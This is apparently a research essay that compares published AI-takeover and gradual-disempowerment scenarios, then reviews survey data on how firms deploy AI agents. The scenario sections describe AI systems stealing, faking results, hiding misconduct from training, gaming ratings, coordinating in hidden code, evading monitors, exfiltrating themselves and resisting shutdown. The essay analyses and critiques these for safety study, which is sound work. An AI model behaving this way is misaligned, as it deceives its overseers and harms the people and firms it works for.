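### Agents with access to the money

Corporate agents are most prominent in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023). The story starts with customer service AI systems that give false information about products or say offensive things. Developers train them to stop, and these problems become much rarer. Some observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety, since a product has to be safe to sell.

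Companies then try open-ended instructions, such as finding a profitable new trading strategy. Some systems find security holes and use them to steal from other people's bank accounts. Others fake data to make a new algorithm look better than the old one, and people use it for a while before noticing that it improves nothing. Developers again train against whatever they have caught. In the story, this teaches the systems to think further ahead. A system that used to steal whenever it could now steals only when it expects to get away with it permanently, which may mean waiting until it can act together with others.

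Karnofsky uses an imagined argument between two people at a developer to explain why deployment continues. One worries about licensing a model ten times larger to all existing customers, including banks and the military. The other shows a chart in which incidents have almost disappeared, and adds that a less careful competitor will go ahead if they don't. The chart would look the same if the systems had only become better at hiding incidents. Researchers who try to read the models' internal activity spend a week on an old case of theft and can't explain it.

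Once AI systems are widely deployed, they closely manage the finances of major companies, write their business plans, work with politicians on laws and run fleets of drones. Then one of them steals a huge sum from a bank, whose own AI systems had switched off the security system that should have stopped the theft. Investigators suspect, and may even prove, that all of these systems had been communicating in a code that humans would struggle to detect and had planned to split the money.

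The bank robbery in Karnofsky's story is the clearest example in any of these stories of a company's own agents betraying it, but parts of the argument are thin. The bank's agents have a motive, since they get a share of the money, but Karnofsky doesn't explain how they came to trust the thief or why none of them reported it. He gives a good reason for concealment, since training punishes only the misconduct that people discover, and a plausible one for adoption, since every developer fears its rivals. However, he simply assumes that the agents can coordinate and that their adoption can't be reversed. Many people in the story demand a halt after the robbery, but it is too late, because by the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, the AI behind it has been much improved and has spread further. Karnofsky doesn't consider whether a bank might still be able to go back to an older system.

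The stories also rarely explain why companies give agents so much authority. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* pointed out that a trading model could take in information about companies and return predictions, which is the most obvious way to build one. Such a model has no access to any account and can't rob a bank. The reader also proposed having an ordinary program run every test of a new algorithm and insert the real figures into the write-up, so that the model couldn't fake them. Both are good answers to the incidents as told. Karnofsky would presumably reply that companies will hand over more control to get better results, and some surely will, but his story requires banks to do so, and banks have long worried about theft.

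Karnofsky meant the story to help readers picture the danger, and he refers them to other essays for the arguments. He thinks its details are very unlikely to match what happens. His later essay *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow.

A story about an assistant called Friendlyface better explains how people gradually lose authority over their agents. Friendlyface can write messages and book flights, but it asks for confirmation every time, and its developer forbids it to run programs on its own initiative. Companies eagerly buy licences for their staff. After some months, the developer's finance chief admits that each morning she reads the emails it has drafted and says "send", sometimes without knowing who the recipient is. The confirmation rule is still in force but no longer provides real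 oversight. The pump maker's buyer, who approves forty proposals before lunch, is falling into the same habit.

A year after its launch, Friendlyface controls the devices and bank accounts of people who oppose it. The story moves too quickly to explain how it got there from drafting emails. The companies that use Friendlyface mainly supply money and goodwill. Rival AI companies lose data and staff, probably because of Friendlyface, while its own developer builds data centres and automated factories that nobody at the company fully understands.

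### Stories that barely need the customers

Other accounts often mention deployment but mean something different by it. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex, mainly by having people rate its work on many kinds of task. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research on computer chips, robots and AI training software. The copies have internet access, but they run in Magma's data centre and work for Magma, not inside other companies.

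Customers matter to Alex as a source of income. Magma uses the money from better products to buy computers, which run more copies of Alex to do more research. Soon the data centre holds something like a civilization far ahead of ours. It sends out software, chip designs, emails, payments and orders for synthetic DNA. Magma's staff can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so they ask instead whether profits are up and people seem better off.

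Cotra gives the most careful argument that an AI would conceal its motives. The people who rate Alex, the AI in her scenario, are sometimes wrong or biased, and in those cases telling them what they want to hear earns a better rating than honesty. Alex understands this and learns to do whatever earns good ratings, which includes seeming safe. While humans are in control, this does little damage beyond flattery and occasional lies. Once Alex could win a fight for control, seizing it would guarantee good ratings permanently, and would also help if Alex turned out to want something else. If Magma, the company training Alex, catches and punishes an early attempt, Alex becomes more patient.

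Cotra expects ordinary safety training to remove most faults that a customer would notice, such as offensive language or an agent that suddenly deletes a codebase. A model could therefore be pleasant and reliable enough to sell and still try to take over later. The pump maker could use its trial period to check whether the purchasing agent orders the right bearings, but not whether it is scheming.

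Cotra considers takeover more likely than not if developers race to build the most powerful models they can, if this way of training keeps working as models grow, and if developers take only basic precautions. She doesn't assert that developers will race or that they will take only basic precautions. She also assumes that the copies could defeat humanity if they wanted to, and tends to speak of them as a single Alex, so she mostly assumes coordination and irreversibility rather than arguing for them.

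She thinks progress will probably be slower than in the story, with more specialized models that keep learning from years of real work, so that deploying one model and training the next become hard to tell apart. Companies' agents would then matter much more, because their daily work would help train later models. She chose the simpler version because it is easier to explain, and she believes most of the argument carries over. The argument about ratings probably does, but her picture of a single civilization in one data centre would have to be replaced by something closer to Christiano's account of a revolt.

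*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is also set inside the developer. A model called U3, produced by a process in which AI helps to improve itself, quickly takes over research at the company that made it. Staff worry about its aims and can't make sense of its internal reasoning, but commercial and international competition are so intense that the company largely ignores their concerns. U3 continues to appear cooperative while it becomes superintelligent and secretly gains control of its creators' infrastructure. The plot depends on what U3 can reach at its developer, and access to another company's purchasing department would add little.

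### Sable and its corporate customers

Corporate customers seem to play a larger part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its middle chapters follow Sable, a model made by the fictional company Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the trouble starts before any customer has seen Sable. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 processors to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable develops a new way of thinking that the monitoring systems can't interpret, because Galvanic had tested them on earlier patterns of thought. It also works out that Galvanic will use the night's results for further training, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving problems to make sure the training strengthens them.

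Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to large companies, which run copies on their own networks. The planted thoughts become active, and the copies recognize one another and start to cooperate. Their first goal is independence. Sable gets a copy of itself out of Galvanic, perhaps by using corporate spies or hiding the data in legitimate file transfers. It then obtains 2,000 processors through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverting capacity from existing server farms. A central copy runs on these processors, unmonitored, and directs the rest.

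This is the best-developed answer to the coordination question in any of the stories. The copies cooperate because one system arranged it before they were separated. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book relies on abilities that leading models don't have, including reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words, and a single mind that improves as it spreads over more machines. AI in Context made a video version in which Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights, and wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not require major breakthroughs. However, separate copies that reason in words would have to do more to stay in agreement, and would leave a record that people can read.

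After the escape, the companies play little part in the story. Sable replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with one of its own design, which Galvanic releases to the public. Copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams and take remote jobs, using generated video to pass the interviews. Sable bribes researchers, sabotages rival developers and looks for ways into biological laboratories. Little of this depends on a trusted position at a big company. Sable steals or earns what it wants, and nothing in SuperSummary's account suggests that it needs its customers' payment authority.

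Sable later makes people depend on AI by designing a virus that gives them twelve kinds of cancer about a month after what feels like a mild cold. Only Sable-mini can work out a cure for each patient, so humanity devotes every available processor to running it. Within six months a tenth of the world's population has died, and resistance to automating the missing workers' jobs disappears. In Christiano's story, companies adopt AI until they can't do without it, which makes a catastrophe possible. Yudkowsky and Soares have the catastrophe drive adoption instead, so evidence on how many firms rely on agents today hardly affects their plot.

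Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider the corporate episode essential either. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have gone straight from the overnight test to superintelligence, skipping the corporate customers, the scams and the virus.

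They claim only the story's ending as a real prediction. They compare it to a game against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, in which anyone can foresee who will win without being able to foresee the moves. The comparison works if a machine is already as far ahead of humanity as Stockfish is ahead of a person, and if people have to keep playing. That situation may never arise if companies don't give the machine useful access, or can withdraw that access in time.

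### Faster progress leaves less time to build a fleet

Christiano's 2019 essay describes fairly broad deployment, but he cautioned that the faster AI progresses, the less likely broad deployment is to come before the crisis. This caveat applies to all of these stories. With very fast progress, he would expect something more like the familiar picture of one powerful system taking its creators by surprise. He thought the basic problems would be the same but would play out inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

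Suppose, for example, that the pump maker needs three months to review a new agent's security, nine months to try it out in purchasing, and two more years before it feels safe enough to lay off its buyers. If a model capable of seizing power appears one year after the first useful purchasing agent, the company has just finished its trial and still employs buyers who can resume the agent's work the next morning. If that model appears after six years, the buyers may have left years earlier.

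In a 2023 talk, Christiano said that if the economic impact of AI doubles every year, it doesn't take very long to go from billions of dollars to trillions. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. Clymer's story lasts about two years, enough time for a fourfold increase. Karnofsky describes thoroughly automated companies, but neither he nor Clymer describes companies reaching that point on Clymer's timetable.

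But access can spread much faster than dependence. Copies of Sable are inside large companies within days, which is enough for an escape. The same could happen with real products. If the pump maker has already given an agent its passwords, and the developer replaces the model behind that agent overnight, the new model gets the old one's access without a new review. Slow adoption therefore protects companies less from theft or sabotage than from becoming too dependent on the agents to switch them off.

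Fast and slow stories therefore have different weak points. In a fast story, society has not had time to become dependent on AI, so the AI has to be extraordinarily capable, as Sable is when it designs its virus. In a slow story it can be less capable, because people have already handed over so much, but the agents have to survive years of bank robberies, investigations and angry legislators. Karnofsky allows that progress could accelerate too sharply for even the warnings in his story to appear. Christiano considered fast progress more dangerous on balance, though a version that takes several years still frightened him.

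### The stories against the five steps

In the table, "argued" means the author gives a reason why the step would happen. "Stated" means the step happens in the plot or the author assumes it. "Skipped" means the takeover does not depend on the step. The adoption ratings refer to companies other than the developer.

| Story | Where the agents that seize power work | Adoption | Authority | Coordination | Concealment | Irreversibility |
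|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 and 2023 | Companies, governments and armies | Stated | Stated | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Karnofsky | Companies, governments and armies | Argued | Stated | Stated | Argued | Stated |
| Friendlyface | The developer and its users' devices | Stated | Partly argued | Stated | Argued | Stated |
| Cotra | The developer's data centre | Skipped | Stated | Stated | Argued | Stated |
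| Clymer | The developer | Skipped | Stated | Stated | Argued | Stated |
| Sable | Customers' networks at first, then stolen computers | Stated | Skipped | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project | The developer, then government | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |

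## Gradual-failure stories in which corporate agents do as they are told

In gradual-failure stories, agents do the work that companies assign them and never conspire, yet people still lose their say over the economy and the state. Karnofsky's bank robbers and Christiano's rebels, by contrast, have aims that their owners never gave them. Better tests for scheming wouldn't settle whether the gradual-failure stories are right. Like the takeover stories, they rest on argument, mostly about competition between firms.

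### Companies that pursue what they can measure

The first part of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* centers on the difference between goals that people can easily measure and goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and count which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Likewise, a police force can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap in how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for the ones that improve a measurement.

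Companies use profit to measure what they deliver to consumers. Christiano expects profit to eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Suppose the pump maker tells a sales agent to raise the share of customers who renew their service contracts. At first the agent answers complaints faster. Later it finds that alarming inspection reports work better, so it writes more of them. The share goes up, as the company asked. The agent is misaligned, since nobody intended it to frighten customers, but it isn't scheming.

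For a while people notice such things, choose better measures and forbid the worst tricks. Eventually this repair work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate it too, and the automated repair starts to optimize for a measure of its own. Investors try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded. Any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a time.

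One reader who commented on the essay expected people to solve this problem by default, since they could use capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Another thought the halfway state was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo harms such as manipulative social media, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the period might be short, with robots taking over perhaps a year or so later. He had focused on it because he thought it included people's last chances to change the outcome. He also said his median expectation was that people would avoid the catastrophe.

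### Automated companies that trade with each other

The story in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

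The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls the result a production web, because it can keep going without input from any company outside it. Within a few years most of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, society depends on the companies too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run out.

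Critch then gives two more versions of the story, both with the same ending as the first. In the second, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries ask for less, attract more of the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

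Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. He likewise thinks that correcting one company or AI system wouldn't be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

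The production web is not a pure case of obedience. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that training tuned for productive business practice during the early boom. Those objectives are a proxy for what the owners want. Owners need drinking water, so software that served them well would work hard to protect it, or would at least warn them plainly. The ending therefore requires either that the software serves its owners badly, which is the ordinary alignment problem spread over many firms, or that the owners all see the danger and can't agree to slow down together. Critch's remedy of more cooperation between competitors makes most sense in the second case, but he says little about why the owners' negotiations would fail when their own lives are at stake.

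### Selection among agents

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that agents might get worse even if most companies start with good ones. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Agents would meet all three if companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works for their competitors.

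In his illustrative story, which he calls speculative, people check the agents' work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save money. Instructions also become vaguer. A company that used to write a detailed brief for each advertisement now asks for a new campaign based on what worked before. To carry out this open-ended work, agents receive bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose out to those that adopt them.

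Competition then acts on the limits that companies set. One firm tells its agent not to break the law, and a less scrupulous firm tells its own agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will tend to earn more. A small advantage is enough if copying is frequent. Say, with invented numbers, that 1% of agents have the looser rule, and that each round of copying multiplies the ratio of loose to strict agents by 1.02. The loose ones become the majority after *n* rounds, where

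1.02ⁿ = 99, so *n* ≈ 232.

This takes 19 years at one round a month, but less than eight months at one round a day. Hendrycks similarly argues that AIs could evolve quickly because their generations can change so often.

But if fines and lost customers cost the loose agents more than they gain, the multiplier falls below one and those agents die out. Hendrycks proposes regulation and other institutions as counterweights, and his argument is strongest where regulators are slow or offences are hard to detect.

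He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's design spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it, so an agent that takes over a clerk's job can be selfish. In the later stages of his story, the winning agents do far more than obey. They deceive their overseers, seek power and make themselves hard to switch off, for example by working their way into power grids and financial systems. The story starts with companies handing over authority for ordinary commercial reasons, but by the end the agents resemble Christiano's influence-seekers.

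### How a firm's choices spread to workers and governments

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest account. They argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and people do the work they depend on. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. AI could remove the need for workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect much of people's deliberate influence to disappear along with it.

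The process can start when the pump maker's rivals replace their buyers with agents, which work all night and which a firm can copy for the price of the computing. The rivals also avoid the minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions that come with human staff. The pump maker then switches to agents too, to match its rivals' prices. It stops training junior buyers because the job seems to have no future, and each year it has fewer people who could take the work back.

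The former buyers look for other jobs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to more complicated ones, but AI might compete for those as well. Unions lose leverage when agents can do the strikers' work. People with lower incomes also spend less, so firms have less reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, several years of rising wages would not be evidence against the story, so it would be hard to test early.

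A state that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to rentier states, which can use income such as oil revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. States also depend on police officers and soldiers who may refuse an order, and automated forces would weaken that check. The comparison with rentier states is suggestive, but oil states differ in many ways, and a democracy that already has courts, parties and a free press when it starts receiving this revenue may develop differently.

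Rules then shift in the automated firms' favour. Companies have long used their money to influence laws and public opinion, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's campaigns as an example. This can continue even if the agents don't want anything. The pump maker's trade association will ask for lighter rules on automated purchasing because its members would save money.

A firm that holds back from automating pays more for the same work and loses customers. A country that holds back may grow more slowly, so the strongest economies could be the ones whose people have the least power. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes the automated firms and pays everyone an income, people no longer go hungry, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

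Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to obtain necessities. The argument for relative disempowerment is considerably stronger. Absolute disempowerment would also require governments to let food and land prices rise beyond their citizens' means during an enormous boom, when setting aside a small fraction of output for them would be enough to prevent it.

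### Two steps fewer, and more weight on the others

The pump maker and its rivals face the same prices, so they make the same choice without any cooperation between their agents, much as shops on a street all open on Sundays once one does. Evidence that agents can't recognize or trust one another would seriously weaken the story of Sable, but not these accounts.

These stories still involve some concealment. Nobody has to hide a plan, but people have to miss what is happening or fail to act on it. Critch's auditors lose their paper trail, the figures in Christiano's world look good because agents are optimizing them, and Hendrycks expects deceptive agents to win in the end. Kulveit and colleagues rely least on concealment, since their citizens could fully understand the trend and still be unable to agree on how to stop it.

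Gradual-failure stories require much wider adoption than the takeover stories. Sable needed a few corporate networks for a few days, whereas these stories require agents in most firms and much of government for years. Surveys of how many companies use agents cover only the start of that process. The agents' authority also has to extend from routine work to the decisions that determine what a company or ministry does. The stories depend most on irreversibility, because no hostile army stops people from reversing course. People have to be unable to do so because they depend on the systems, or because those who would lose from a reversal are too powerful.

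Removing two steps doesn't necessarily make a story more likely. With the invented figure of 70% per step, five steps gave about 17%, and three steps give about 34%. But slow change gives people decades in which to respond. If that lowers the chance of irreversibility to 20%, the total is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%, which is less than for the longer chain.

Critch is far more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate that humanity has a 50% chance of gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put four fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the arguments in his 2021 post don't produce a number like it.

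### Owners, voters and courts

One objection is that people keep legal control throughout. Shareholders can still replace the pump maker's board, Parliament can ban automated purchasing, and a judge can freeze the company's accounts.

Defenders of these stories reply that a right is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it. Critch's board members are worried, but they can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Christiano's investors receive misleading advice about what their money has achieved. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological growth. England's landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports the claim that owners would lose relative influence, but gives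 no reason to expect that they will be unable to feed themselves.

Critch points out that courts applying American competition law consider whether consumers are worse off, and consumers in his story enjoy an abundance of cheap goods. That would make an antitrust case difficult. But courts also hear cases about pollution, fraud and negligence, and there would be ample grounds for such cases against a company that was using up a city's drinking water. His argument is stronger for the early years, when the harm is a loss of influence that nobody can measure in money.

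Elections continue in these stories, but voters lose control over decisions as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. If people do demand a shutdown in Critch's story, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments distracted by successive visible crises stop paying for the expertise they would need to challenge automated decisions. In his simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than measurements of real institutions, so they illustrate the argument but add little support.

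All of these replies describe people failing to use powers they still have. That can happen. Small shareholders in ordinary companies, for example, rarely vote. But it is less obvious that people would remain passive after the losses became painful, since voters can punish a government for high unemployment without understanding how a purchasing agent works.

### Whether society would stand by

Jedlička (2026) makes the most general form of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where Kulveit and colleagues are one of his two main targets. He credits them with bringing the economy, culture and the state into the discussion. But he thinks they treat technology as developing by its own logic while society adjusts to it, and neglect how institutions, interests and beliefs shape it in return. In their account, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and nothing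 counteracts this.

Jedlička describes several possible sources of resistance. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to its actual effects, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money. If workers blame AI for layoffs, they may organize against it even if bad management was the real cause. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters bargained and went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

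He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and the public debate about it. He thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

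The criticism is right that these stories go too smoothly, but it makes Kulveit and colleagues sound more complacent than they are. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural resistance, and they ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. Part of their answer is that automated surveillance and policing would make protest less effective. That depends on automated policing arriving before the protests do. Accountants who lose their jobs in the next few years could vote, strike and march long before any government had an automated police force.

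Some of Jedlička's points support the gradual accounts. He says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He expects workers and businesses that depend on AI for their income to form a powerful bloc in its defence, which is close to how Kulveit and colleagues think the rules would shift. Differences between countries protect people only if the cautious countries can stay cautious. In Critch's third version, they can't, and Jedlička doesn't show that they could. He accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. His paper makes a quiet, uniform decline less plausible, but a contested decline could still have the same outcome.

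### Whether competition takes control or only tasks

Competition can push a firm to let agents do more of its work, but these stories also depend on firms giving up decisions about the work's purpose, its limits and when to stop. If the pump maker's agent chooses between three suppliers of bearings, the company has delegated a task. It delegates control when the agent sets its own spending limit or decides which kinds of pump the company will make, and nobody there can overrule it in practice.

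Kulveit and colleagues say that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They offer general reasons why automated decisions may be faster and better, but no figure for what oversight costs. The figure matters a great deal. Take two firms of equal size that reinvest all their profits. One automates everything and earns 10% a year on its capital. The other keeps people in charge of the main decisions and earns 9%. After 20 years the second firm is

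(1.09 / 1.10)²⁰ ≈ 0.83

times the size of the first, which is a disappointment for its owners but no reason to close. If oversight cuts its return to 5%, it ends up at only 39% of its rival's size and may well have gone under or been bought.

Critch's argument from speed is strongest where deals take seconds, as in securities trading, because a firm that waits for a human signature misses the deal. Much of industry is slower. If steel castings take six weeks to arrive, a pump maker loses almost nothing by letting its buyer consider the order for a few hours. It would lose more by reviewing every small purchase, but it can let agents make those within set limits and have people review the large contracts and the limits themselves. A rival that skips review saves money but risks having an unsupervised agent commit it to a ruinous contract, which would also hurt its ability to compete.

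In Hendrycks's story, companies remove the checks because nothing has gone wrong for a while. A monopoly could remove the checks for the same reason, so complacency explains their removal at least as well as competition does. This makes their removal easier to prevent, since a bank or insurer could require a firm to keep the checks without putting it out of business.

Christiano's version depends least on competition. Managers can lose control without deciding to give it up if they delegate reporting along with the other tasks, because they then judge the agents' work by figures the agents produce. The pump maker's directors see renewals rising and conclude that customers are happy. A manager who phoned ten customers a month would learn about the frightening inspection reports, but this check would be much harder to apply to a business that nobody understood.

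A company can also lose control as its staff lose skills. Ten years after it trained its last buyer, the finance director may still sign large orders without knowing whether the prices are reasonable. Some firms would find it harder than others to rebuild that knowledge or switch to another system.

A law that required human decisions in every firm would remove the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but foreign ones might not have to follow it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. By the same reasoning, a rule that takes up one afternoon of the pump maker's directors' time each month could last a long time.

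## How widely companies use agents and how much they leave to them

The pump maker would count as a company that uses AI even if it only gave its staff a chatbot. It could also run a purchasing agent that drafts orders but leaves the buyer to place them. It hands over real decisions only when the agent places some orders itself, as it is allowed to do below €2,000. The takeover stories depend on agents that act without approval in a great many firms, but the surveys with the best samples count firms that use any AI at all.

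### Companies that have AI and companies that run agents

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms did so between November 2025 and January 2026 and forecasts a rise to 22% within six months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, puts the July figure at 22%.

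Comparisons over longer periods are riskier because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any business function", which includes simple jobs such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) put adoption at roughly 9% in mid-2025, and some of the apparent doubling by the end of that year comes from the new wording.

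Counting firms also understates how many people work at firms that use AI, because most firms are small. If nine workshops had ten employees each and one factory had 410, and only the factory used AI, then 10% of the firms would use it, but that 10% would employ 82% of the workers. Weighted by employment, the Census figure of 18% becomes 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption at 50% to 60%. This matters for the takeover stories because a few big banks and software companies could expose the economy more than thousands of cafés. But 57% of the firms that have adopted AI use it in three functions or fewer.

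*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent source on companies' use of agents, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The survey covered how far organizations had got with agents, which it tookto be systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said theirs was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% the year before. Scaling meant that the organization had gone beyond experiments and pilots. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

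The survey ran online in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly uses AI, compared with about one in five American firms in the Census data. McKinsey's sample leans towards large companies, and probably towards people interested in AI, so 40% may be too high for large companies in general. The rise from 27% to 40% is better evidence than the 40% figure itself, because McKinsey used similar samples in both years.

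A firm can also count as scaling agents if only one department does it. Across organizations of all sizes, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Some of these respondents may have mistaken other software for agents. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, a software vendor's report, found that only 13% of the leaders it surveyed could easily tell an agent from an assistant or a simple chatbot.

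In both years, about 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had contributed to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes. Most companies could presumably still give up their agents without much harm to their results. But 60% of respondents expect their organization to invest more over the next year, and 32% said theirs had decided against buying at least one piece of software because coding agents let it build its own. A company that does this often will own a lot of code that no supplier maintains, and it may come to need agents to maintain that code.

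Many small businesses use AI, but few leave much to it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme, 86% of whom used AI in August 2026. Only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, in which 6% of small-business workers who use AI said they use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

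### How far an agent gets before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on agents in ordinary companies. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Research prototypes in the same survey ran for many more steps.

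Of the 20 teams, 16 define their agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, for example, prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifying risks, in that order. It does each task by itself but can't change the order or the goal. Another investigates faults in a computer system and writes reports for engineers, but isn't permitted to change anything. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment with automatic checks on its output.

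Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up capability to gain control. Reliability was the practitioners' biggest difficulty, and 74% of those who described their methods relied on people to check the agents' output. This reliance does little harm because most of the agents do jobs where an answer within minutes is fast enough. The researchers recruited the sample largely through their own networks and collected the data between April and November 2025. They present their findings as evidence of how teams build agents, not as a fixed estimate of how common each practice is.

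Surveys of managers show a similar pattern. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, asked 418 IT and security professionals in January how their organizations run agents. Of these, 53% said agents act autonomously on low-risk tasks while people review riskier ones, 24% said a person is involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. A company that sells security for AI agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Because the company benefits if readers worry about uncontrolled agents, the low 13% figure is somewhat more believable. In a survey that Fortune (2025) covered, 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks.

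Executives' statements about future autonomy are much less steady. PYMNTS (2026) reports that 98.3% of the chief product officers it surveyed in August 2025 refused to grant agents meaningful autonomy, but by November only 63.3% did. Companies rarely change their controls that fast, so the drop probably reflects a change in mood more than in practice. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous, with human oversight, within four years. Similar forecasts about jobs have already proved too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

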